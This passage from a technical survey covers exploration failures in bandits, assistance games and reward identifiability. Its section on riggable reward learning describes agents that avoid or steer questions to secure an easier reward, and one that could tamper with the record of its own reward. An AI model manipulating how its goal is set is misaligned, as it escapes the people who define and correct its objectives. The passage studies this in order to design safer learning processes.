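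Slivkins and colleagues prove that an agent that never experiments can still succeed in linear contextual problems if the contexts are diverse enough. The features of each action must vary in every direction, independently of the other actions' features. Whatever the agent does, its average rewards across the contexts then give it as many independent equations as there are unknown weights, so it could solve for the weights. Even a little variation is enough in the long run. But in earlier work they cite on randomly perturbed contexts, the bound on regret is inversely proportional to the size of the perturbation, so a perturbation one tenth the size makes the bound ten times as large.

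The agent must also be able to apply what it learns in one context to another. In the example, a third hypothesis could be that B earns 0.9 on the foreign-language requests but only 0.3 on the rest. The best policy under this hypothesis is to use B for the foreign-language requests and A for the rest. If hypothesis 1 is true, this policy earns 0.9 and 0.6, just as the third hypothesis predicts, although using B everywhere would be better. The third hypothesis is therefore a decoy even though the requests vary. Lipschitz contextual bandits allow many hypotheses like this, and greedy agents fail on almost all of these problems. Linear problems can also have decoys if some feature belongs to only one action, since no other action provides information about that feature's weight.

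Richer feedback can help too. Slivkins and colleagues extend the result to agents that see more than the reward, such as the sales of each product in a shop. The agent then adopts the hypothesis under which everything it has seen is most likely. A decoy must now match the truth on all the feedback that its best policy produces, not only the average reward. If users who would have preferred B tend to write longer replies to A, an assistant that takes reply length into account can get unstuck without trying B.

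This extension still assumes that the agent observes its reward, so it doesn't cover an assistant for which approval is only evidence of what the user values. For such an assistant to get stuck, a decoy's best action would only have to draw the feedback that the decoy predicts.

Many problems have infinitely many hypotheses, because a weight or a price response can take any value in a range. Slivkins and colleagues give a partial answer for these problems when the number of actions is finite. The agent succeeds if knowing an inferior action's reward to within some margin is always enough to show that it is inferior. It can fail if there is a decoy and every reward function within a certain distance of that decoy is also among the hypotheses. Some problems meet neither condition. When the agent gets stuck, its estimate may keep changing forever even though its action stays the same.

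### When greedy succeeds, so does almost anything

Slivkins and colleagues also argue that a greedy agent deserves very little credit when it succeeds. They prove that in a self-identifiable problem, any algorithm's regret grows more slowly than time if the algorithm stops taking an action once the data determine that action's reward and show that it is inferior. An algorithm could meet this condition with almost no strategy, for example by repeating one action for as long as it is the best action under some hypothesis that fits the data.

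They call this condition mild, arguing that a reasonable algorithm wouldn't take an action that neither provides new information nor uses the information the algorithm already has. But in the three-option example, the posterior-mean agent violates the condition by taking A, even though A's reward is known and A is inferior under both hypotheses.

If the assistant had only one request to answer, A would be the right choice. It is a mistake only because the same request keeps coming back. The result excludes agents that hedge between hypotheses, so it doesn't show that all sensible-looking agents succeed in self-identifiable problems.

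### Greedy agents in a large experiment

Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2021), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, found that a greedy algorithm did surprisingly well, although greedy algorithms should often do badly if decoys are so common. They turned 524 datasets, including medical, text and gene-expression data, into simulated contextual bandits. For each example, the algorithm saw the features, chose a label and learned the loss for that label only. The score was the average loss over the whole run, so mistakes made while exploring counted against an algorithm.

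They compared the greedy algorithm with several that explore deliberately. RegCB chooses the label with the best optimistic estimate. Cover-NU maintains a set of policies trained to favour disagreement among them. Bag-greedy trains several policies on randomly reweighted versions of the data, and epsilon-greedy occasionally picks a label at random. The table gives the number of datasets on which greedy did significantly better, minus the number on which it did significantly worse.

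| Compared with | Fixed settings, costs of −1 and 0 | Fixed settings, costs of 0 and 1 | Settings tuned for each dataset, costs of −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegCB | −9 | −62 | −32 |
| Cover-NU | +11 | −17 | −88 |
| Bag-greedy | +48 | +38 | −21 |
| Epsilon-greedy | +53 | +51 | +59 |

The comparisons with fixed settings used 322 datasets, and the tuned comparison used 521. In the first column, greedy ranks second, behind RegCB. The margins are also small relative to the number of datasets. In the 2018 version of the study, which used 324 datasets, greedy did significantly better than RegCB on 8 and significantly worse on 16, with no significant difference on the other 300. Greedy looks worse when every algorithm gets its best settings for each dataset, perhaps because greedy has fewer settings to tune.

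This doesn't contradict the theory. The examples in these datasets vary a great deal and the algorithms fitted linear models, which is the combination that favours a greedy agent. Bietti and colleagues themselves suggest that the variety of contexts explains much of the result. They add that random tie-breaking and the noise of online learning may have caused some accidental exploration. (Chance can help when a model samples its answers, too: Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, prove low regret for a greedy method that does so, a point that matters for language-model training.)

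The algorithms also had few chances to get stuck on these datasets. In the 2018 version, 404 of the 525 classification datasets had only two possible labels, and 364 had no more than about 1,000 examples. A failure that is rare, or that does serious harm only over a long run, would hardly affect the results. But greedy was also competitive when there were more options. On 36 datasets with at least ten labels, it finished one dataset ahead of RegCB and four behind Cover-NU. A more serious limitation, acknowledged in the study, is that the data were stationary, unlike the data in many real applications.

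The experiment also provides some evidence that underestimates are harder to correct. The algorithms' estimates started at zero. If a correct label has a loss of −1 and a wrong one has a loss of 0, an untried label starts out looking wrong, so a greedy algorithm tends not to try it. If the losses are 0 and 1, an untried label looks correct until the algorithm tries it. Bietti and colleagues found that the pessimistic start hurt greedy on some datasets. They then added a shared baseline, which quickly learns the average loss and applies it to every label, so that untried labels no longer look as bad as possible. When they could choose for each dataset whether to use the baseline, greedy's record against Cover-NU improved from 41 wins and 33 defeats to 60 wins and 15 defeats.

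Optimism isn't always better, though. Greedy did significantly better with costs of −1 and 0 than with costs of 0 and 1 on 136 datasets, and significantly worse on 42. Bietti and colleagues think this is because algorithms are often wrong early on, so assuming a label is wrong is a good first guess. Trying every label that might be good can lead to a higher total cost than occasionally missing a good one.

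Even where greedy scored well, its records were of little use for judging other policies. Bietti and colleagues already knew how well a policy of choosing labels at random would do, so they checked how accurately each algorithm's records could estimate it. Greedy's records gave poor estimates because it had mostly chosen a few labels that looked good. Epsilon-greedy usually performed worse, but its records gave much better estimates because it had tried every label some of the time.

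## Does planning ahead prevent it?

Greedy agents get stuck because they put no value on information. A planner chooses each action for the total reward it expects, including later reward it can gain from what it learns now. Economists usually keep this total finite by multiplying a reward one round away by a discount factor δ (delta) between 0 and 1, a reward two rounds away by δ², and so on. One point per round forever is then worth 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 points if δ is 0.9.

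A low discount factor δ can represent doubt about whether there will be another round, as well as impatience. An assistant whose user has a 10% chance of leaving for good after each request should plan with a δ of 0.9.

### A trial that pays for itself

In the three-option example, A wins approval 60% of the time under both hypotheses, while B and C each win it 90% of the time under one hypothesis and 20% under the other. A greedy agent at 50–50 picks A forever, which is worth 0.6/(1 − δ). Suppose a planner tries B once and then sticks with whichever option looks best. It expects 0.55 in the first round and 0.795 in every later round, so it gives up 0.05 now for a gain of 0.195 per round afterwards. The trial is worthwhile if

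0.195 × δ/(1 − δ) > 0.05,

which means that δ must be greater than 0.05/0.245, or about 0.204. Even an assistant that sees only a 21% chance of getting another request should try B. The exact threshold is slightly below 0.2, because the agent can also change its mind after later responses.

A planner this patient never picks A, whatever its belief. Its prospects are worst at 50–50. Suppose news moved its belief from 50–50 to either 0.7 or 0.3, with equal probability. The news couldn't hurt, because the agent could ignore it. The hypotheses are symmetric, so the agent's prospects are the same at 0.7 and 0.3, and they must be at least as good as at 50–50. So if experimenting beats settling for A at 50–50, it does at every other belief too. The agent always picks B or C, every response helps to separate the hypotheses, and its belief converges to the truth.

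### When the planner gives up

The two-option example turns out differently. A again gets approval 60% of the time, and B gets it 90% of the time under hypothesis 1 and 30% under hypothesis 2. Let q be the agent's belief in hypothesis 1 and let δ be 0.9. Trying B once instead of A lowers the immediate expected reward by 0.6 − (0.3 + 0.6q), or 0.3 − 0.6q.

Suppose, generously, that a single trial revealed the truth for certain. With probability q the agent would discover that B is better and gain 0.3 in every later round, which is worth 0.3 × 0.9/0.1 = 2.7 today. Trying B can therefore pay only if

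2.7q > 0.3 − 0.6q,

or q > 1/11. Below that belief, even perfect information would not repay the cost. Putting off the trial doesn't help, because A leaves the belief where it is, so the agent never tries B again.

One real response provides much less than perfect information, so the agent gives up on B sooner. In the full solution to its planning problem, it stops trying B once its belief in hypothesis 1 falls below about 0.15. If an agent that starts at 50–50 tries B and the user refuses, its belief drops to 1/8 and it picks A from then on. When hypothesis 1 is true, the first try ends this way 10% of the time, and later refusals raise the total to about 12%. Planning roughly halves the risk here, since a posterior-mean agent that also started by trying B would get stuck about 22% of the time.

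More patience lowers the risk further but doesn't eliminate it. With a discount factor of δ, even perfect information isn't worth the reward given up to get it when the agent's belief is below (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). This threshold is 1/101 when δ is 0.99, and it reaches zero only when δ is 1.

Giving up can be rational even though it sometimes leaves the agent wrong. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, about one in ten of the planners that give up on B are making a mistake. They can't tell which ones they are, and the other nine would together lose more by checking than the one would gain. A planner that wrongly gives up loses an average of 0.3 approvals per round for as long as it runs. Regret counts every round equally, so the planner fails by that measure even though it is optimal by its own discounted one.

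The two examples differ because hypothesis 2 in the two-option example is a decoy. An agent that becomes nearly sure of it sees little reason to try anything but A. In the three-option example, the surer the agent becomes of either hypothesis, the more attractive it finds an informative option.

### Sellers who plan and still don't learn

Economists have studied this problem for sellers who don't know the demand for their product, starting with Rothschild (1974) in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*. As Harrison and colleagues describe it, Rothschild's seller picks prices from a finite list, discounts the future and follows the best possible policy. Rothschild showed that even this seller is not certain to learn the true demand. Rothschild's title refers to a slot machine because, as *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* explains, the seller's problem is often like choosing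 between two slot machines with unknown payouts. After enough bad luck at the better price, the seller may abandon it and never collect the data that would correct the mistake. The two-option assistant has the same problem, except that it already knows the payout of one option.

McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, found that a seller that can charge any price can also fail to learn. Such a seller could experiment at almost no cost by changing its price by a penny, whereas a seller with a finite list has to move all the way to another price. McLennan's seller knows that one of two straight demand curves is correct, and the curves cross at one uninformative price. For suitable curves and low enough discount factors, the optimal price stays close to the greedy one, so the seller's belief meets the same barrier as a greedy seller's.

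The pricing example from Harrison and colleagues shows why a small experiment may not be worth its cost. At a belief of 2/3 in the flat demand curve, the seller charges 1 and expects to earn 0.5 per customer. If it charges 1.10 instead, its expected revenue falls by 0.005. The customer's response moves its belief up by 0.030 or down by 0.024, and adjusting the price to the new belief raises expected revenue by about 0.00013 per customer. It would take nearly 40 more customers to recover the cost. A smaller experiment doesn't pay off any faster, because halving the change in price cuts both the cost and the benefit to about a quarter. (The seller would also go on learning once its belief had moved away from 2/3, so the true payback is quicker than this.)

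Whether to experiment therefore depends on patience. Loertscher and McLennan point out that choosing an almost uninformative action is generally a mistake when the discount factor is close to 1. So in McLennan's example, a very patient seller's price must jump from one side of the crossing to the other as the seller's belief changes.

Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, went beyond pricing and studied an agent that controls any random process whose parameters it doesn't know. They proved that under general conditions the agent's beliefs settle, though not necessarily on the truth. The optimal policy leads to complete learning in some problems, but they give a class of examples in which it is optimal never to learn the true parameters. They also cover bandits with correlated arms, in which trying one option provides evidence about others.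 The three-option example is one of these, because a response to B is also evidence about C.

An agent can also earn the maximum without knowing everything. In *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991) asked whether an agent eventually earns the highest payoff available, first when it sees its payoffs exactly and then when there is noise. In their analysis, the answer depends heavily on local properties of the payoff function, such as its smoothness. Without noise, smoothness could matter because an agent partway up a smooth curve can take a tiny step to see which way is uphill and lose almost nothing. If payoffs jump, a tiny step may not reveal a much better payoff just beyond it. Even on a smooth curve, small steps around one peak may not reveal a higher peak further away.

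All four papers assume an endless series of rounds and discount the future. Harrison and colleagues call the discounting crucial to McLennan's result. When later rounds count for more, less doubt is needed to justify another test.

These sellers also learn from people who don't share their interests. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* studies a buyer who may turn down a price to influence later ones, and finds that the seller often does best by posting prices that reveal nothing useful. An assistant is usually in a better position because its user wants it to learn.

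### When to ask, when to wait and when to act

Assistance games build this shared interest into the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues trace the idea to Fern and colleagues in 2014 and to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The person's goal is drawn at random at the start, and the assistant can base its choices on everything both have done so far, but not on the goal.

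According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that if the person's way of behaving is fixed, finding the best assistant is a single-agent planning problem in which the goal is a hidden part of the situation. The assistant is therefore a planner like those above, but it can also learn from what the person does.

We can work out what such an assistant should do in the daily-draft example. It believes with probability 0.6 that the user wants a brief write-up, and the user replies to each draft with an exact score. The right draft earns 10 points, the wrong one earns 0, and the digest earns 7 either way. Once the assistant knows what the user wants, it earns 10 points every morning. With δ = 0.9, the points from tomorrow onwards are worth 90 today.

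| This morning's choice | Expected reward today | Value of later mornings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, at a cost of 1 point, then send the right draft | 9 | 90 | 99 |
| Send the summary and learn from the score | 6 | 90 | 96 |
| Send the digest today and every day | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Send the digest and learn from the user's own behaviour before tomorrow's draft | 7 | 90 | 97 |

If the user's behaviour won't reveal anything, the assistant should avoid the digest. It should ask if the penalty for asking is less than 4 points, and otherwise send the summary and learn from the score. If the user is about to reveal the answer, perhaps by cutting down a full report meant for someone else, the last row applies. The assistant should then send the digest and wait for that evidence, unless the penalty for asking is less than 3 points.

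If the assistant gave "brief" a probability of 0.95, it should act without asking. The summary would be worth 9.5 points today and would still reveal the truth, for a total of 99.5, so even a question that subtracted only 1 point would no longer be worth asking.

The assistant can also start on the parts of a task that are the same under most hypotheses. In the Minecraft game, it can dig the foundation knowing very little about the plan, but it needs to know a lot to add the final decorations. While it digs, what the person builds provides evidence about the rest of the house. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* credits Shah and colleagues with showing that such an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning.

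None of this guarantees that the assistant will learn the goal. The two-option example is an assistance game if the user can only approve or refuse, and the optimal assistant still sometimes gives up on B by mistake. The assistant also needs an accurate model of how people behave. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate may serve them badly. For example, if it takes silence for approval, it will become more confident as it waits without being better informed.

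### What computers can now solve

Earlier assistance games typically had about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), on their far larger Minecraft game. The assistant gained a point for correctly placing or breaking a block and lost a point for doing so incorrectly. Early in training it knew almost nothing about the house, so most of its attempts lost points. The clearest pattern in the noisy rewards was that acting lost points, so the assistant learned to leave the blocks alone and built almost nothing. The best variant of PPO built 7% of the house.

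Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A neural network uses the game's history to predict which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search then uses these predictions to simulate the results of different actions, and training moves the network's own choices towards the search's. The resulting assistant built 27% of the house. It did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training, so the improvement didn't come from extra computation during the game.

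The method also needs a simulated person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight models of human behaviour. Models that pursued the goal as well as possible built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Models that only imitated people predicted their actions well but completed less of the house than people did. Combining imitation with search gave the best results. With help from an assistant trained on this combined model, the simulated person needed 179 building actions, compared with 245 alone, and completed slightly more of the house.

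Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. This is good evidence that an assistant can act under uncertainty and learn from corrections in a large game. It is weaker evidence about asking questions, because the assistant could only move, place or break blocks, or do nothing, so it had no way to ask the player anything. Laidlaw and colleagues expect that training language models in assistance games would encourage them to ask clarifying questions, but leave that to future work.

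*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) is a theoretical study of a person and an assistant who interact over repeated rounds. In each round the person has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds. The main difficulty is developing a shared code that lets the assistant work out what to do from the person's actions. The paper measures regret against the best pair of policies they could have chosen with hindsight.

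With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ such pairs. But an assistant's policy works like a menu, with one response for each thing the person might do, and the person chooses the entry that best suits today's preference. Adding an entry usually helps less when the menu is long, because a long menu is more likely to contain something suitable already. Mathematicians call this property submodularity, and efficient methods can find good approximate solutions to problems that have it.

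The paper uses these methods to give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. They guarantee a total reward of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best achievable total, minus a shortfall that grows roughly like T^(3/4) over T rounds. Cutting the average shortfall per round to a tenth therefore takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code that lets the person signal a change of policy, the shortfall grows only like the square root of T, and the same cut takes 100 times as many rounds.

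No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. The limit applies even if one planner chooses both players' policies, so it comes from the difficulty of the computation, not from a lack of evidence. It is a worst-case limit, and particular games may be much easier.

These guarantees don't show whether the daily-draft assistant can get stuck. They hold only if the person follows a prescribed algorithm that rarely changes strategy, so that the assistant can keep up, and few users would do that. The preferences may vary but must not depend on what happens during the game. The paper also leaves open how to extend its framework to long interactions under one fixed preference, which is the assistant's situation.

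### An agent that gains by not asking

In the cases so far, the person already has a goal, and their answer is evidence about it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes cases where the answer can instead determine the goal. In its example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever career the parent names.

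They turned this into a small grid world. Some money lies one step north of the agent and is worth 10 points if the agent's goal is to be a banker. A stethoscope lies one step south and is worth 1 point if its goal is to be a doctor. Each move subtracts 0.1 points. The agent can visit either parent, and the first answer it receives fixes its reward function. If it asks neither, it gives each career a weight of one half.

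In one version, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent knows this. If it asks the nearer parent and then fetches the stethoscope, it earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it goes straight for the money without asking, it credits itself with half of the banker's reward, for a nominal value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, so it doesn't ask. Under the correct goal the money is worthless, and the true value of this choice is −0.1. Armstrong and colleagues compare this agent with a corrected one, whose goal is whatever its mother would have said if it had gone straight to her. The corrected agent already knows the answer, so it goes directly south to the stethoscope and earns 0.9.

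Like the assistant that keeps choosing A, this agent avoids an action that would settle the question, but its problem isn't confounding. It knows exactly what its parents would say, whereas the assistant doesn't know what it would learn from B. The assistant would also welcome information it could get without sacrificing reward, because a planner that treats an answer as evidence can always ignore it. This agent would refuse to ask even if asking required no sacrifice, because the answer would replace an easily satisfied goal with a harder one.

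A Bayesian agent can't expect an answer to move its belief in a particular direction, but this agent gives "banker" a weight of one half and knows that asking would reduce it to zero. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function that it expects, on average, to end up with.

Riggable agents can ask too much as well as too little. In another version, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", and the agent again knows this. The riggable agent walks to its mother, gets the answer it wants and comes back for the money, earning 9.5. The corrected agent earns 9.9 because it doesn't need to hear an answer it already knows.

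Preventing rigging isn't enough to make the agent learn the right goal. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The agent can't expect to push the result towards "banker", but it can still choose whom to ask, and it chooses its father because he is closer. It calculates that this choice is worth 5.2, but if the mother's answer is correct, the choice is worth only 2.45, while an agent that walks to the mother earns 5.0.

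Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose a stricter condition, which they call uninfluenceable learning. The goal must depend only on facts about the world that the agent can't change. In their example, an agent that must maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time can write its own. It would gain nothing by tampering with the envelope if it instead had to maximise the reward someone would have written had the agent never been switched on. Assistance games meet this condition because the person's goal is set at random before either player acts.

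This remedy wouldn't help the assistant stuck on A, which never had any control over what its user wanted. More foresight wouldn't help the riggable agent either, because it avoids its parents after foreseeing the consequences of asking them. Making a goal uninfluenceable is also difficult in practice. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, so designers have to work out a great deal in advance.

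## Which differences between rewards can no data reveal, and when do they matter?

Planning and experimenting help an agent only if some action would produce different feedback under the hypotheses it holds, and for some pairs of rewards no such action exists. For example, an assistant that learns only from comparisons can't tell whether two drafts are worth 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. This is called partial identifiability, which means that several rewards fit a kind of data equally well, even with unlimited data.

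### When ambiguity does no harm

The assistant should send the first draft in either case, so it doesn't need to know which numbers are right. But suppose it could also send nothing, which is worth 0, and the drafts might be worth −1 and −2. If they are, the user would rather receive nothing, but comparisons of the drafts would look the same because the first is still worth 1 more than the second.

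Skalse and colleagues turn this observation into a general test. They treat a data source as a function that takes a reward and returns the unlimited data that reward would produce. Rewards that produce the same data form a class, and a learner that fits the data perfectly may end up with any reward in the true reward's class. A use of the reward, such as finding the best policy, is also a function, and it groups together rewards that lead to the same result.

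Ambiguity is harmless if every class of the data source fits inside a single class of the use. For a data source f and a use g, this condition means that g(R₁) = g(R₂) whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂). Comparisons of the two drafts put the rewards (2, 1), (102, 101) and (−1, −2) in one class. If the assistant only has to pick the better draft, all three lead to the same choice. If it may also send nothing, the third reward leads it to do so while the other two do not, and the condition fails.

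The test also shows when combining sources helps. A score for the first draft doesn't reveal the second draft's reward, and comparisons between the drafts don't reveal the level of either, but together the score and comparisons determine both rewards. Processing the data can't recover a distinction that was missing from it.

Whether data are good enough therefore depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a system built to imitate an expert can work well even if it is wrong about the expert's motives, while a system built to discover those motives can't. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) takes the same two steps for preferences with several objectives, first working out which rewards produce the same comparisons and then what they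 still guarantee.

### Moving reward along a chain

In tasks with several steps, much of the ambiguity comes from potential shaping, which changes when an agent receives its reward but not which behaviour is best. We choose a number Φ(s), called a potential, for every state s the agent can be in. The potential of any state that ends the task must be 0. A step from state s to state s′ then has the new reward

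R′ = R + δΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where δ is the discount factor.

Suppose an agent has to write a report. From the state Start, it can go to Outline and then to Done, or go straight to Done. Let δ be 0.9, and let the potentials be 2 for Start, 10 for Outline and 0 for Done.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to Outline | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 |
| Outline to Done | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
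| Start to Done | 5 | 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 |

Under the original reward, writing an outline first is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and skipping it is worth 5. Under the shaped reward, they are worth 7 and 3. Both values fall by 2, the potential of Start, so writing the outline is still worth 4 more. The potential of Outline cancels out because it adds 0.9 × 10 to the first step's reward and subtracts 10 from the second's, which is discounted by 0.9. The same happens at every intermediate state of a longer chain.

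Under the original reward, the user values a finished report, but under the shaped one, the user values an outline and gets nothing from seeing it completed. If we set the potential of Start to 0, the three shaped rewards become 9, 0 and 5, and the totals stay at exactly 9 and 5. We therefore couldn't tell which step had earned the points, even from a user's precise scores for whole tasks.

This ambiguity is harmless if the agent only needs the best policy. According to Skalse and colleagues, Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment.

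### What each kind of data fixes

Someone who always acts optimally reveals which actions are best, and nothing about by how much. Any rewards that put the outline ahead would fit, whether it wins by 4 points or by 4,000. (This assumes that the person sometimes takes every action that ties for best. Otherwise a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behaviour at all.)

Someone who acts noisily reveals more. If the noise follows the Bradley-Terry model, a person with the outline task would skip the outline with probability 1/(1 + e⁴), or 1.8% of the time, and an observer who knew the noise level could infer that the gap was 4. The observer still couldn't detect potential shaping or tell how reward is divided among an action's random outcomes. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, rewards of 5 and 5 produce the same behaviour as rewards of 105 and −95, because both average 5. Skalse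 and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state.

Comparisons of fragments reveal the most about the reward. A fragment is a stretch of behaviour of any length, including a single step or no steps. If people prefer a step to nothing with probability p, and the noise level is 1, the reward for that step is ln(p/(1 − p)). With unlimited such comparisons, the learner can determine the reward of every step that can happen.

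Noisy comparisons of whole tasks reveal only the differences between totals, so they can't separate the two columns of rewards in the outline example.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Everything except which actions are best |
| Noisily optimal behaviour | Potential shaping and redistribution among random outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible steps |
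| Noisy comparisons of whole tasks | Shaping with the same potential for every starting state, and rewards for steps that no task can reach |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | The scale of rewards and, in some environments, everything except their order and which are zero |

In a fixed environment, every source in the table except the last is always enough for finding the best policy.

The result for fragments is weaker in practice because researchers usually compare fragments of equal length. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the total for every two-step fragment rises by 4, so comparisons between them stay the same. But the agent now gains 1 point per step, so its best policy is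 to avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues report that this problem appeared dramatically in their own experiments. Comparing one step with no steps would expose the error.

People may also judge a fragment by more than the reward within it. In one of their examples, one fragment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't hit yet, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the second contains a penalty, but most people would probably prefer it.

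### Why mistakes are informative

Noisy comparisons reveal more about rewards than perfect ones, because the frequency of people's mistakes shows how far apart the rewards of two items are. If people always choose the item with the higher reward, their choices are the same whether the difference is 0.1 or 10. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they choose it 52.5% of the time if the difference is 0.1 and 99.995% of the time if it is 10.

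The size of a difference in reward matters whenever an agent has to weigh good outcomes against bad ones. In a counterexample from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0, while a gamble has an even chance of a win or a loss worth −10. If a win is worth 11, the gamble averages 0.5 and the agent should take it, but if a win is worth 9, it averages −0.5 and the agent should refuse. People who compare outcomes without error prefer a win to safety and safety to a loss in both cases, so their answers can never reveal whether to gamble.

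Noise solves this problem in principle, but the number of answers needed depends heavily on how much noise there is. At a noise level of 1, people would wrongly prefer safety to a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if a win is worth 11, and once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. Nobody could collect enough answers to detect that difference. At a noise level of 10, people would choose the win 75% of the time if it is worth 11 and 71% if it is worth 9, and about a thousand answers would usually be enough to tell the two values apart.

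The noise must also have the right form. Suppose people choose the better item 90% of the time, however large its lead. Their mistakes then carry no information about the size of the lead, and a learner that assumed the Bradley-Terry model would infer a lead of 2.2 for every pair. It might detect the mismatch, because if A leads B by 2.2 and B leads C by 2.2, A should lead C by 4.4, not 2.2. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for noisy comparisons depend on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

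The failure can occur without chance. Knox and colleagues give another counterexample in which every action has a fixed outcome. One exit from a building takes a single step and loses 10 points. Another takes two steps, which lose either 4 points each or 6 points each. In both cases, people who compare single steps without error always prefer a step towards the longer exit. But that exit loses 8 points in total in the first case and 12 in the second, so it is the better exit only in the first.

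Asking the person whether they prefer the safe option or the gamble would settle which one to choose. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in their theory of utility that preferences between lotteries reveal the relative sizes of differences in reward, even when the answers contain no noise.

Knox and colleagues propose a different model, in which people prefer the fragment that departs less from the best decisions. If a win is worth 11, gambling is the right decision even when it loses, so people prefer either result of the gamble to the safe option. If a win is worth 9, they prefer the safe option. Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons made this way always identify the best policies, with or without noise. Their model predicted real people's preferences in a simple delivery game better than the standard model did. But their model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which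 is least likely in the tasks where they most need help.

### Ambiguity an agent makes for itself

These results mostly take the data source as given. An acting agent partly chooses its data source. Skalse and colleagues don't make this connection, but joining their test to the theory of greedy agents suggests a useful distinction. (The distinction and the names for it are an inference from that work, not established terms.)

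Ambiguity is feedback-made when two reward hypotheses predict the same feedback for every action the agent could take. Exploration cannot remove it, so the agent needs another kind of feedback. Ambiguity is policy-made when the hypotheses predict the same feedback for the actions the agent does take, but different feedback for some action it avoids. The agent can remove this ambiguity by trying that action or by asking a well-chosen question about it.

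Either kind may be harmless or harmful. In the examples below, A and B are options with the average rewards shown, and the agent always chooses A.

| | Hypotheses agree about what is best | Hypotheses disagree about what is best |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback-made | Comparisons of drafts worth 2 and 1, or 102 and 101 | Noiseless comparisons of outcomes, with a win worth 11 or 9 |
| Policy-made | A earns 0.6, and B earns 0.5 or 0.3 | A earns 0.6, and B earns 0.9 or 0.3 |

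An agent that always chooses A gets feedback only about A, so its data cannot distinguish between hypotheses under which A earns 0.6. If the remaining hypotheses are that B earns 0.5 or 0.3, A is best under both, and the agent loses nothing by never learning about B. If they are that B earns 0.9 or 0.3, the ambiguity matters because B is best under the first and A is best under the second.

A decoy can therefore also be described as a reward hypothesis whose best action is inferior and produces data that can't tell the decoy from the truth. In the two-option example, that happens only if B really earns 0.9. If B earns 0.3, the agent is just as ignorant but loses nothing, so harm requires a disagreement about what is best, but such a disagreement doesn't prove harm.

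A posterior-mean agent can also suffer from policy-made ambiguity without a decoy, as it does in the three-option example.

When feedback creates harmful ambiguity, even a clever guessing rule can't help much. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, prove that if two worlds always produce the same data but have different best actions, any method will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them.

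Skalse and colleagues prove that when a learner watches someone act optimally and sees only the states that person visits, the rewards in unvisited states can take almost any value. The only restriction is that leaving the usual path must be worth less than staying on it. Suppose the path through Outline is worth 9, and another step from Start leads to a state that nobody visits. A hypothesis can make that state worth 1,000 as long as the step into it loses more than 891 points, because 0.9 × 1,000 − 891 = 9. By contrast, a person who acts noisily takes every action some of the time, so only the rewards for unreachable steps remain unrestricted.

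Data from an agent's own policy leaves even more reward hypotheses indistinguishable than data from an expert. When an expert avoids a state, that is evidence that going there isn't worthwhile, but a greedy agent's avoidance reflects only its current reward estimate. It provides no evidence about the reward itself, so the agent shouldn't treat its own behaviour as support for the estimate that produced it.

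The closest published precedent is *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016). It separates representational unidentifiability, such as a change in the units of reward, from experimental unidentifiability, which observations in other environments can remove. However, its learner chooses the environments in which it watches an expert, not its own actions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) is closer to the case of an agent that acts while it learns. In its games, the learner's behaviour creates the environment to which the other player responds, so the learner influences what it can find out. The goal is to identify only the part of the other player's reward that matters strategically.

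### When the environment changes

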